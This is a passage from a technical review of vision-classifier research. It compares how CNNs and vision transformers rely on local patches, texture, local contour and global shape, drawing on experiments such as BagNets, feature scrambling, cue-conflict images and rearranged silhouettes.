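A network that depends on how the eye and the paw are arranged would generally break this rule. So would a network for which either one is enough, because covering the second would matter much more once the first was covered. Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid and covered every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. They measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted,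 but interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. The correlation can miss some interactions, because it would still be perfect if covering all the squares together always had exactly half the effect that the equation predicts.

Another experiment tested whether VGG-16 needs the overall layout of an image. A texture synthesis algorithm generated new images that matched the originals in the average statistics of a network's features but not in layout. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, so errors roughly doubled, but the network still recognised most of the images. People find many of them very hard to recognise. The algorithm matches statistics of the kind of features that VGG computes, which gives VGG-16 an advantage. It does not work for ResNets or DenseNets, so the result can't be extended to these deeper networks.

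Finally, they used BagNets to predict which parts of an image matter to other networks. They covered the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with the most evidence according to a BagNet, about 13% of the image, and recorded the probability that the tested network still assigned to its leading class. For comparison, they also chose squares with several methods that use the tested network's own internal calculations, the best of which was DeepLIFT.

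| Network tested | Probability left, squares chosen by BagNet-17 | Probability left, squares chosen by DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The BagNet was better than DeepLIFT at finding the important squares, even though it had no access to the network under test. This is good evidence that BagNets and ordinary networks depend on the same places in the image, but weaker evidence that they use those places in the same way. A dog's eye can affect the output of a network that merely detects eyes, and also of one that checks whether the eyes are above the muzzle. As in the additivity test, VGG-16 was closest to a BagNet, and the deeper networks were less sensitive to the loss of small patches.

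### Why similar accuracy does not show a similar strategy

BagNet-33 and ordinary networks also found the same classes easy or difficult. But two networks could each recognise 80% of the dogs and fail on different dogs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compare errors image by image. If two classifiers have accuracies p_1 and p_2 and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

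c_exp = p_1 · p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)

Error consistency is κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the observed share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of images by chance, which gives a κ of 0. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. In their experiments, sixteen ImageNet-trained CNNs were more consistent with one another than people were with other people, while the consistency between CNNs and people on line drawings was close to zero.

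Two classifiers that share a strategy must make consistent errors, but even identical errors would not prove that they work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same list by different steps.

Vision transformers use the order of their patches but can do almost as well without it. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), training a ViT without position codes, which tell it the order of its patches, lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. Swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels in the same way in every training and test image lowered it by 25.2 points. The content of the patches therefore seems to matter far more for the task than their order.

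Yet ViTs trained with position codes do depend on them. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) found about 20 internal features in each of four such ViTs that represent bands of rows or columns. When they moved these features between patches without changing the image, top-1 accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points. Some of this drop may be due to the false position information, which could do more harm than having none. Still, the small loss from training without position codes does not measure how much a normally trained ViT relies on them. Similarly, a BagNet's accuracy shows how much of ImageNet can be solved with small patches, but not how much an ordinary ResNet relies on them.

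### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Comparing existing networks with different receptive fields is not enough to determine how field size affects accuracy, because the networks also differ in many other ways. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* found no consistent relation between the two. ResNet-152 and Wide-ResNet-50-2, for example, are about equally accurate, although ResNet-152's field is more than three times as wide.

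Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, 2023) instead trained networks of the same basic design with fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels, which they set by changing the width of some filters between 1, 3 and 5 pixels. Only the largest field covers the whole 224-pixel image. They call these field sizes "effective receptive fields", following *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017), which defines the term to include every pixel that can influence a unit. Luo and colleagues use the same term for the smaller region with any real influence, so the field sizes here are upper limits on that region.

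The networks learned to classify human-drawn sketches, photographs of animals, or ImageNet images. The sketches are black lines on white, with no texture or colour. Accuracy on both sketches and animals rose with the size of the field, much more steeply for sketches, and then levelled off. Wider filters also give a network more adjustable weights, which might have explained the improvement, so Farahat and colleagues gave a network with an 11-pixel field as many weights as the 227-pixel one. It improved only slightly, and on sketches it was still less accurate than a normal network with a 15-pixel field.

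A larger field might help simply because it gathers more local evidence, regardless of arrangement. To test whether arrangement matters, the researchers added a second network:

1. They trained a network with a limited field, such as 11 pixels, and then froze its weights. They removed its final averaging and classification steps, which left a grid of features that each describe one small patch.
2. They trained a second network to classify the image from this grid. Its 3-by-3 filters combine neighbouring positions, and its field covers the whole image.
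3. They trained another copy of the second network on the same features in scrambled positions, with the same scrambling for every image.
4. They trained a further copy with 1-by-1 filters, which can't combine different positions, to find out whether extra layers help by themselves.

Scrambling features avoids two problems caused by cutting up and rearranging the photograph itself. Cutting a photograph into squares breaks any part that crosses a cut and adds sharp edges where unrelated squares meet. Here the first network processes the intact image before the scrambling, so each feature still describes a real piece of the object and only its position is wrong.

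The fixed scrambling doesn't destroy information, since one could in principle reverse it, but it makes spatial relations very hard for a CNN to learn. A CNN applies the same filter everywhere, so it can normally learn once that a dog's nose is just above its mouth. After scrambling, the nose and mouth are far apart, and the direction and distance between them depend on where the dog was in the photograph.

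The 1-by-1 network improved accuracy only slightly on all three datasets, so most of the benefit of the second network came from combining positions. In a separate test, Farahat and colleagues scrambled the features only at test time, using the networks trained with true positions.

| | Sketches | ImageNet | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and classes | 75,471 in 125 classes | 1.2 million in 1,000 classes | 37,322 in 50 classes |
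| Gain from a second network, true positions | Large for small fields | Small | Small |
| Gain from a second network, scrambled positions | Smaller, at 11 and 23 pixels | None | None |
| Loss from scrambling only at test time | Very large | Intermediate | Fairly small |

Arrangement mattered most for sketches and least for animals. A short line in a sketch could belong to almost any object, while a small piece of an animal photograph may contain a distinctive coat. Scrambling features at test time reduced accuracy most for networks with small fields, whose features describe only fine detail. This scrambling also gives the second network an unfamiliar kind of input, which might reduce accuracy by itself. But accuracy fell much less when the researchers scrambled features only among neighbouring positions, so the loss of the overall arrangement seems to be the main cause.

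### Differences between classes

ImageNet's overall result was intermediate, but its classes differed widely. For each class, the researchers divided the F1 score after scrambling by the F1 score before it. (F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with the share of its answers for that class that are correct.) With 11-pixel features, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across the ImageNet classes that the network recognised reliably, but only from 0.61 to 0.96 in the animal dataset. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras were among the ImageNet classes least affected by scrambling. Water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts, which have no characteristic surface pattern, were among the most affected.

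Classes with low ratios for the 11-pixel features were much less sensitive to scrambling when the first network had a larger field. One possible explanation is that a larger field lets the first network combine fine details into a distinctive part, such as a wheel, which scrambling can move but not break up.

The networks also differ in their internal responses. For each network, the researchers measured how much its responses to the two images in every pair differed, then compared the resulting patterns between networks. The smaller a network's field, the less its pattern resembled that of the 227-pixel network, especially on sketches. The 11-pixel network tended to respond similarly to three kinds of bird, jacamars, bee-eaters and hummingbirds, which share colours and local details. So even though small-field networks can be fairly accurate on photographs, their internal responses differ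 from those of a large-field network by more than a little noise.

### The limit at 47 pixels

Widening the first network's field beyond 47 pixels had little effect on performance, even for sketches. A 47-pixel square covers about 4% of a 224-pixel image. Farahat and colleagues conclude that CNNs use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and they found no evidence of features for the global shape of an object. They explain this with the trade-off that Ullman and colleagues described, in which small features occur in too many classes and large ones in too few examples of the right class. If an object fills half of the image, a 47-pixel square covers about 9% of the object, which is close to the median of 11% at which Ullman's fragments were most informative.

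The result is better evidence of what the task requires than of what the networks use. The plateau in accuracy means larger features add little, but a network with a 227-pixel field might still use some of them in place of smaller ones, just as ViTs use position codes even though they could perform almost as well without them. The plateau is also an average over classes. The 227-pixel network was significantly better than all the others, including the 95-pixel one, on the 20 ImageNet classes most sensitive to scrambling, but had no significant advantage over the 95-pixel network on the 20 least sensitive.

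### Why larger fields can make smaller crops recognisable

The researchers also searched for the minimal recognisable configurations of each network, by cropping images towards their corners until the network failed. Networks with larger fields recognised smaller crops. This may seem surprising, since no single feature in a network with an 11-pixel field spans more than 11 pixels.

This happens because a small feature is weak evidence for any one class. A black and white edge occurs on zebras, but also on crosswalks, piano keys and printed pages. An 11-pixel network can combine such clues only by averaging them, so it needs a large part of the zebra before the average clearly favours one class. A 227-pixel network can have a feature for a zebra's face, which hardly anything else activates, so a crop of the face may be enough. A network with larger features can therefore need less of the image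 to classify it.

The difference between networks was largest for sketches and smallest for animals, as this explanation predicts. Adding a second network with true positions reduced the difference, but adding one with scrambled positions did not. Arrangement therefore seems to have made the larger features more specific.

The researchers enlarged every crop to 224 pixels, which may account for some of the effect. After five cropping steps, a crop is about 53 pixels wide and is magnified roughly four times, so an 11-pixel field covers less than 3 pixels of the original picture. The 227-pixel field still covers the entire crop. Some very small crops in the animal dataset also counted as recognised because they came from classes that the networks tend to predict when they can't identify the image.

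### Ordinary classifiers as averages of local scores

In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) splits the class scores of ordinary classifiers into local scores, rather than building a special network from small patches. This works for any classifier that, like ResNet-50, ends with global average pooling followed by a single set of class weights, because its class scores are averages of local scores. Skipping the averaging gives the class scores at each of the (typically 49) positions. Karjauv relates this to multiple-instance learning, in which each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. Here the photograph is the bag and the positions are the items.

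To test whether a network can learn local answers from such labels, he generated images with three to five geometric figures and labelled each image with just one of them, chosen at random. No classifier can predict which figure was chosen, so the best possible accuracy is about 26%, which the networks reached. But at positions that contained a figure, a ResNet-18 predicted a correct figure 94% of the time, and a small ViT did so 63% of the time.

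Karjauv examined five pretrained networks on ImageNet and found that in more than 90% of images, at least one position on the object had the correct class as its highest score. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, the networks classified only 4 to 23% of whole images correctly, but at least one position was right in 31 to 57%. This suggests that averaging often hides correct local evidence. The standard is lenient, however, because a network gets 49 chances to be right on each image, and a user cannot tell from the scores which position is correct.

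These local scores look much like a BagNet's, but they don't have to come from small features. Each score in a ResNet-50 can depend on the whole image, and a transformer's attention mixes information from across the image before the network computes the scores.

Karjauv's results show this mixing. Swin and MaxViT, two networks that use attention, gave the correct class at one or more background positions in about 90% of images. When he covered the object, the figure fell to 36–38%, so much of the evidence at background positions must have come from the object. For the three CNNs, the figure fell from 35–55% to 25–35%. Covering an object can also create misleading evidence. Covering a garden spider in one photograph made a ResNet-50 label parts of the surrounding web "garden spider". The same happened when an image generator removed the spider first and Karjauv applied the cover to the empty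 web, so the cover itself was at least partly responsible.

Averaging features doesn't necessarily discard their positions either. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) showed that CNNs can keep information about absolute position after averaging, because different feature maps can respond to different parts of the image. If one map responds only to fur near the top and another only to fur near the bottom, their averages still show where the fur was.

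A change to the final step can also alter the local scores without much effect on accuracy. When Karjauv replaced the single set of weights in a ResNet-18 with a three-layer network, ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object positions with the correct class fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. He suggests that the new layers may rely on combinations of features that exist only after averaging, such as a wheel from one position and a saddle from another.

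Researchers can also use local scores to follow the effect of an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image computed to alter a classifier's answer and usually too small for people to notice. Karjauv used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how each pixel affects the score of a chosen wrong class, here "sombrero", and shifts the pixels slightly to raise that score while keeping the total change within a limit. Over 20 steps, the answer at one position after another changed to "sombrero", until the wrong scores outweighed the correct ones in the average. This example used a single image. Because the network averages scores rather than counting votes, a few positions with extreme scores could be enough to change the network's answer for another image. The example also doesn't show that the perturbation worked through small features, because each position's score can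 depend on pixels far from it.

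## Do classifiers rely on texture or on local shape?

The success of BagNets does not show whether small patches are useful for their surface pattern or their contours. The best-known answer for ordinary networks, based on an experiment with pictures such as a cat with elephant skin, is that they depend on surface pattern.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture indicate different classes. They used style transfer, which gives the object in one picture the surface of another. The program takes a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, and adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained CNN's responses to it meet two conditions. At each position, the deep features must resemble those for the cat, which keeps the cat's contours in place. The overall statistics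 of the features must resemble those for the elephant skin. These statistics form a table called the Gram matrix, with one entry for each pair of feature maps k and l:

G_kl = Σ_p f_k(p) · f_l(p)

Here f_k(p) is the response of map k at position p. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where.

The experiment had 16 categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and aeroplane) and six everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. For animals, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the bottle texture shows many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had classified all of these pictures correctly.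 The researchers combined them into 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and excluded the 80 images whose two categories matched.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing of the image. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions were to choose the category they saw, with no mention of shape or texture. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories. They then calculated

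shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by local texture, whereas people use global shape. People showed a substantial shape bias even when told to ignore the shape and name the texture.

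Scoring each answer as either overall shape or texture leaves out local shape. If a network answers "bottle" for an image of a cat covered in small bottles, the answer counts as texture, even if the network recognised the outline of a single bottle.

### What the conflict images contain

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the experiment. The texture pictures contribute colour and pieces of outline, so parts of chairs are visible in an image that combines a boat's shape with a chair texture. The Gram matrix makes this likely, because a deep feature may respond to an entire chair leg, and matching that feature's statistics then puts chair legs into the new image. Style transfer also covers the background with the texture, while the shape cue stays within the object. Finally, the icons on the answer screen were silhouettes, which may have biased unsure participants towards the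 shape.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested the objection about the background. They took the original conflict images, painted everything outside the object white, and in some versions also shrank the object. The network was the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 throughout. The last two columns of this table follow from their figures:

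| Change to the images | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 88% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89% | 38% | 5% |

Removing the background texture turned a strong texture bias into a shape bias. Some of the change occurred because the white background makes the outline stand out more, but shape bias still reached 55% when the researchers put a landscape behind the object instead. They had expected the effect of size, because shrinking an object to half its width reduces its surface area to a quarter but its contour length only to half.

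They also trained small networks on artificial images containing coloured circles, simple shapes and patches of texture. When two features indicated different classes, the networks tended to follow the one that covered more pixels, whether it was a colour, a shape or a texture. So the original figure of about 22% depends heavily on how much of each cue the images contained.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, measured shape bias by testing whether a network's internal response to an image was closer to its response to another image with the same shape or to one with the same texture. When they gradually faded out the background, shape bias rose in every model they tested. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, it rose from 2% to slightly more than 50%. An untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape, probably in part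 because the two matching shapes covered the same pixels. However, shape bias stayed above 50% in all models when the researchers moved the objects to random positions.

The human figure is also hard to interpret, since people in 2018 may have chosen the shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in conflict images. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

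### Why a high shape bias does not mean global shape

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a network uses shape more or because it uses texture less. Kim and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical networks, one that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another that matches them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. In *FlexiViT* (2022), real vision transformers with larger patches had a higher shape bias, mainly because they recognised fewer textures. Shape bias also rose slightly in the last row of Wolff and Wolff's results, even though the number of shape answers fell.

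Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, on average 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. When they restricted the choice to the experiment's categories, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. The same networks would thus have a shape bias of about 16% with all the classes and 40% with the restricted set.

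Kim and colleagues propose a benchmark that shows each cue on its own, with ten categories that people recognise by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten that they recognise by texture (such as brain coral). It scores a network by how high the correct class ranks among all its answers. A standard ResNet-50 shows no clear preference on this test, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But the benchmark tests the two cues on different categories, so the balance depends on which categories the researchers chose.

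Networks that identified the shapes in conflict images well also tended to do well on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes. The shape cue in conflict images therefore seems to consist mostly of local contours.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, reached a similar conclusion using an odd-one-out test. Each trial contained a photograph and two synthetic versions with the same local patterns in a different layout. People picked out the photograph in 85.5% of trials. A standard ResNet-50 did so in 69.4%, and one trained on stylised images, which had the highest shape bias of the models tested, did so in only 52.6%. Doshi and colleagues found that shape bias accounts for only about 41% of the variation in how well 86 models recognise objects by the arrangement of their parts.

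### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict between cues altogether by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories, and changed each one in four ways:

- They cut it into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, to disrupt global shape.
- They did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape as well.
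- They smoothed the texture with a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour and so removes fine patterns but keeps strong edges.
- They removed the colour.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, again for a fifth of a second. They chose from a list of category names in alphabetical order, without icons, and could also click "not clear". The researchers tested 12 models on the same images. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each kept, for people and six of the models:

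| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT trained on images with text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

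The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the smoothing, and the 6 by 6 shuffle reduced its accuracy far more. A network that depended mainly on fine texture should have lost the most accuracy from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape.

How a network is trained seems to matter at least as much as its architecture. Training the same ResNet-50 design for longer, with more varied changes to the training images, more than doubled the accuracy left after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The plain ViT had no clear advantage over the ResNet-50 trained this way, although *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) had found a higher shape bias in ViTs than in traditional CNNs. But better training doesn't always help, since EfficientNet also had a modern training procedure. CLIP was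 closest to people in every condition except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

The gap between people and networks is partly due to the scoring. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, while people just had to choose that category. Counting the highest-scoring category as the network's answer raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy on the 6 by 6 shuffle from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's from 65% to 75%, which is almost the same as people's.

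The choice of photographs may also have affected the results. Apart from some additions for aeroplanes, knives and ovens, they were those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain plenty of evidence that a ResNet-50 can use, so losing one cue may reduce accuracy less than usual. The 16 broad categories also make texture less important, since a classifier can tell a dog from a truck without using the texture of the fur.

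A further analysis with all 1,000 ImageNet classes supports this suspicion for texture. On average, a class kept only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The shuffle still did more harm in 88% of classes. The exceptions included zebras, spider's webs, guacamole and stone walls, which all have distinctive patterns. Texture therefore matters more for ImageNet than the 80% indicates, but still less than local shape.

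### Medical and satellite images

In a second experiment, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. These collections have different numbers of classes, so the researchers corrected for guessing:

relative accuracy = (A_changed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

A value of 1 means that the change did no harm, and 0 means that the network was reduced to guessing.

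For ordinary photographs, shuffling again reduced performance most. With two cues removed at once, networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very badly with colour alone. Results for medical images were more varied. Removing colour caused a large loss in most collections, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions but not for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing did moderate harm for tissue and blood cell images and little for skin and retina images.

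For satellite images, smoothing the texture caused substantial losses in all five collections, and shuffling mattered less than for ordinary photographs. Many of the classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are large repeating patterns. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the losses from removing texture or colour by up to 20%, so earlier training also has some influence. Since the architecture was the same everywhere, a preference for one cue can't simply be a fixed property of CNNs.

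### What shuffling does to a picture

The 6 by 6 shuffle disrupts more than local shape. It rearranges an object's parts at least as thoroughly as the 3 by 3 shuffle, and it also breaks up the parts and separates neighbouring ones. A muzzle with the eyes above it might fit into a 75-pixel piece but not into a 37-pixel one. The difference between 83% and 28% therefore shows how much the network needs structure that fits only into the larger pieces, which could be the contours of one part or the arrangement of two or three. This agrees fairly well with the feature-scrambling experiment of Farahat and colleagues, in which fields wider than 47 pixels brought little further improvement.

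Shuffling also creates seams, where unrelated pieces meet in a sharp edge. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from shuffled pictures onto the intact photographs, as lines two pixels wide:

| | 4 by 4, seams only | 4 by 4, shuffled | 8 by 8, seams only | 8 by 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
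| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

For the standard ResNet-50, the 8 by 8 seams alone caused about half of the total loss of accuracy. Part of this effect comes from a real loss of shape information, because the lines interrupt contours, but the rest is an artefact of the method. The seams might also explain most of the 17% that this network lost in the 3 by 3 shuffle, so that figure is weak evidence that it uses global shape. The seams barely affected ConvNeXtV2's accuracy, but it still lost most of its accuracy when the pieces moved, which is much better evidence that the rearrangement itself reduces accuracy.

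At 8 by 8, the modern ResNet-50 kept far more accuracy after shuffling than the standard network did, although it was no better with seams alone. Its advantage therefore probably doesn't come from having learned to ignore seams, even though modern training often includes pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another, which creates similar seams.

Researchers have disagreed about what a shuffled picture tests. In an early use of the method, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut pictures into grids from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8 and shuffled the pieces to destroy shape while preserving texture. If shuffling does this, high accuracy on a shuffled picture is a sign of texture use. But a piece of a 2 by 2 grid can contain a dog's whole head, so this only holds for very small pieces. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition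 for Image Classification* (2025) rejected shuffling as a way to isolate texture because the task was almost trivial for some architectures and very hard for others, including VGG and Inception networks.

### Did both changes remove the same amount of information?

A network may lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing because it relies more on shape, or because the shuffle was more severe. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing with a bilateral filter left about half of the fine variation in the images, while a 6 by 6 shuffle reduced two measures of edge structure to 21% and 15% of their original values. These percentages aren't directly comparable, but the two changes clearly differed in strength.

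Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match them. They described each image by simple measurements of coarse and fine detail at many positions, without using a neural network. They then calculated how well these measurements separate the 16 categories, as the ratio J of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The damage done by a change is

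SDI = 1 − J_changed / J_clean

Jiang and colleagues disrupted shape by warping the pictures smoothly, which avoids seams, and removed texture with an ordinary blur. They compared the two changes using the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which is 0.5 for a change that halves J. At equal SDI, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warp. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

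There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, the measurements depend on position, so moving an ear by a few pixels can lower J even though the ear is just as easy to recognise. A warp might therefore get a high damage score without removing much useful information, and the comparison would then understate how much networks rely on shape. Second, the blur also softens contours. It reduced one of the two measures of shape to 57% in the researchers' check, so a network that relied on the sharp outline of a beak would also do worse on blurred images. The researchers acknowledge that their result depends on the changes and measurements they chose.

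The two studies conflict less if one distinguishes the size of a feature from the fineness of its detail. CNNs are sensitive to blur, which shows that they need fine detail. They are also sensitive to the 6 by 6 shuffle, which suggests that this detail must stay in place across a few dozen pixels. A detailed local contour, such as an eye or the edge of a beak, is consistent with both results. So are some textures, if their pattern is coarse enough to span a few dozen pixels.

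### How this fits with the success of small patches

At first sight, the 6 by 6 result seems to contradict the BagNets. A BagNet ignores the order of its 33-pixel patches and is still quite accurate, so why should shuffling pieces of 37 pixels do so much harm? The reason is that the cuts rarely fall between the patches. A BagNet looks at overlapping patches all over the image, and most of these would straddle a cut. Simple geometry gives the share of patches that remain whole, with pieces 74 and 37 pixels wide:

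| Patch width | Whole after 3 by 3 shuffle | Whole after 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 86% | 66% |
| 17 pixels | 71% | 37% |
| 33 pixels | 44% | 2% |

A BagNet with 33-pixel patches would thus lose nearly all of its intact patches in the 6 by 6 shuffle, even though it has no information about how the object is arranged. Patches that straddle a cut may still be useful, so accuracy may not fall as far as one would expect from the table. But the accuracy of a classifier whose features are about 30 pixels wide should fall steeply between the two grids, even if none of its features spans the whole object.

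After the finer shuffle, the standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy, or 36% with the more lenient scoring. A network that relied only on very fine texture should do much better, because two thirds of its 9-pixel patches would stay intact. Even allowing for the seams that shuffling creates, much of ResNet-50's evidence probably comes from patches wide enough to contain a piece of contour.

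## Do classifiers notice when an object's parts are in the wrong places?

A picture of a dog with its tail attached to its nose contains nearly all the contours of a normal dog. A classifier that uses only local contours should still label it "dog", while one that uses the configuration of the whole animal should at least become less confident. In experiments with silhouettes, the CNNs of the 2010s were hardly sensitive to such changes. In a newer test, models differed widely, and the best ones approached human performance.

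### Shapes without their usual surface

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two CNNs trained on ImageNet. They used pictures that people easily recognise by shape but that lack the object's usual surface. The table shows for how many pictures the correct label was among a network's five highest-scoring labels:

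| Pictures | AlexNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 photographs of glass figurines | 0 | 2 |
| 40 outline drawings | 1 | 2 |
| 40 black silhouettes | 15 | 20 |

VGG-19's first guess was "web site" for a glass goose and "chain" for a glass fox. Its top five guesses included the right label for a glass grand piano, but not for five other photographs of glass pianos. When the researchers filled the silhouette of one object with the surface of another, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, the network's top five guesses included the label for the shape in 8 of 40 cases and the label for the texture in 7, so it usually identified neither.

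VGG-19 correctly identified half of the plain black silhouettes, compared with the 0.5% expected from guessing. This fits the partial success that Kubilius and colleagues had found. The network must again have used contour, but the figure's colour also mattered. It recognised only 7 of the same silhouettes in white on black and 9 in red on white. When the researchers kept only the outlines, it recognised 3, although the contours had not changed. Baker and colleagues suggest that black figures resemble photographs taken against the light, which may have been in the network's training data. Thin black lines on white apparently look more like an envelope, a label that appeared in VGG-19's top five for 19 of the 40 outline drawings.

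VGG-19's wrong answers suggest that it used local pieces of contour. When a bear's silhouette was simplified to mostly straight segments, people still saw a bear, but the network's answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but nothing like a bear's body plan. The network also recognised more silhouettes of manufactured objects (13 of 20) than of animals (7 of 20). A hammer's claw or a trombone's long tubes alone can identify the object, while many animals have similar legs and tails and differ more in their proportions.

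### Rearranged parts and jagged edges

For a more direct test, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one version of each by moving the parts around while keeping most of the local contour, and another by giving it a sawtooth edge while keeping the overall shape. Ten people saw each version for one second and wrote down what they thought it was.

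| | Intact | Parts rearranged | Jagged edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, correct label in top five | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, correct answers | 97% | 28% | 92% |

The 97% figure is for 24 other silhouettes. The paper gives 23% for the rearranged ones in one passage, but its results for the individual objects average 28%. Even with unlimited time, people recognised only 37% of the rearranged objects. The network failed only on the shirt, though its top five answers included "sweatshirt". Baker and colleagues conclude that these CNNs have access to local shape but not global shape.

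The contrast between people and the network is striking, but it comes from six pictures and one network. Rearranging the parts also had some effect on VGG-19, which gave the correct label a probability that was on average 2.3 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the rearranged ones. The jagged edge is harder to interpret because it adds a misleading local cue as well as removing a useful one. VGG-19 often gave labels for curly-haired dogs such as poodles, so the false sign of fur may have outweighed any information the network had about global shape.

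People also had a different task from VGG-19, which had to divide its probability among 1,000 labels, none of which means "pieces of a violin". People could write whatever they liked, and all of them said that the rearranged figures weren't real examples of the objects. One participant saw "some pieces of a broken guitar" in the rearranged violin. Some of the human errors may come from people who recognised a part and noticed that the whole was wrong.

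### Circles made of corners

A network might contain information about global shape that doesn't affect its answers because other cues are stronger. In *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), Baker, Lu and colleagues looked for such information by retraining networks to tell circles from squares. In restricted retraining, they changed only the last set of weights, so the new classifier had to use the features the network had learned from ImageNet. In unrestricted retraining, they let all the weights change.

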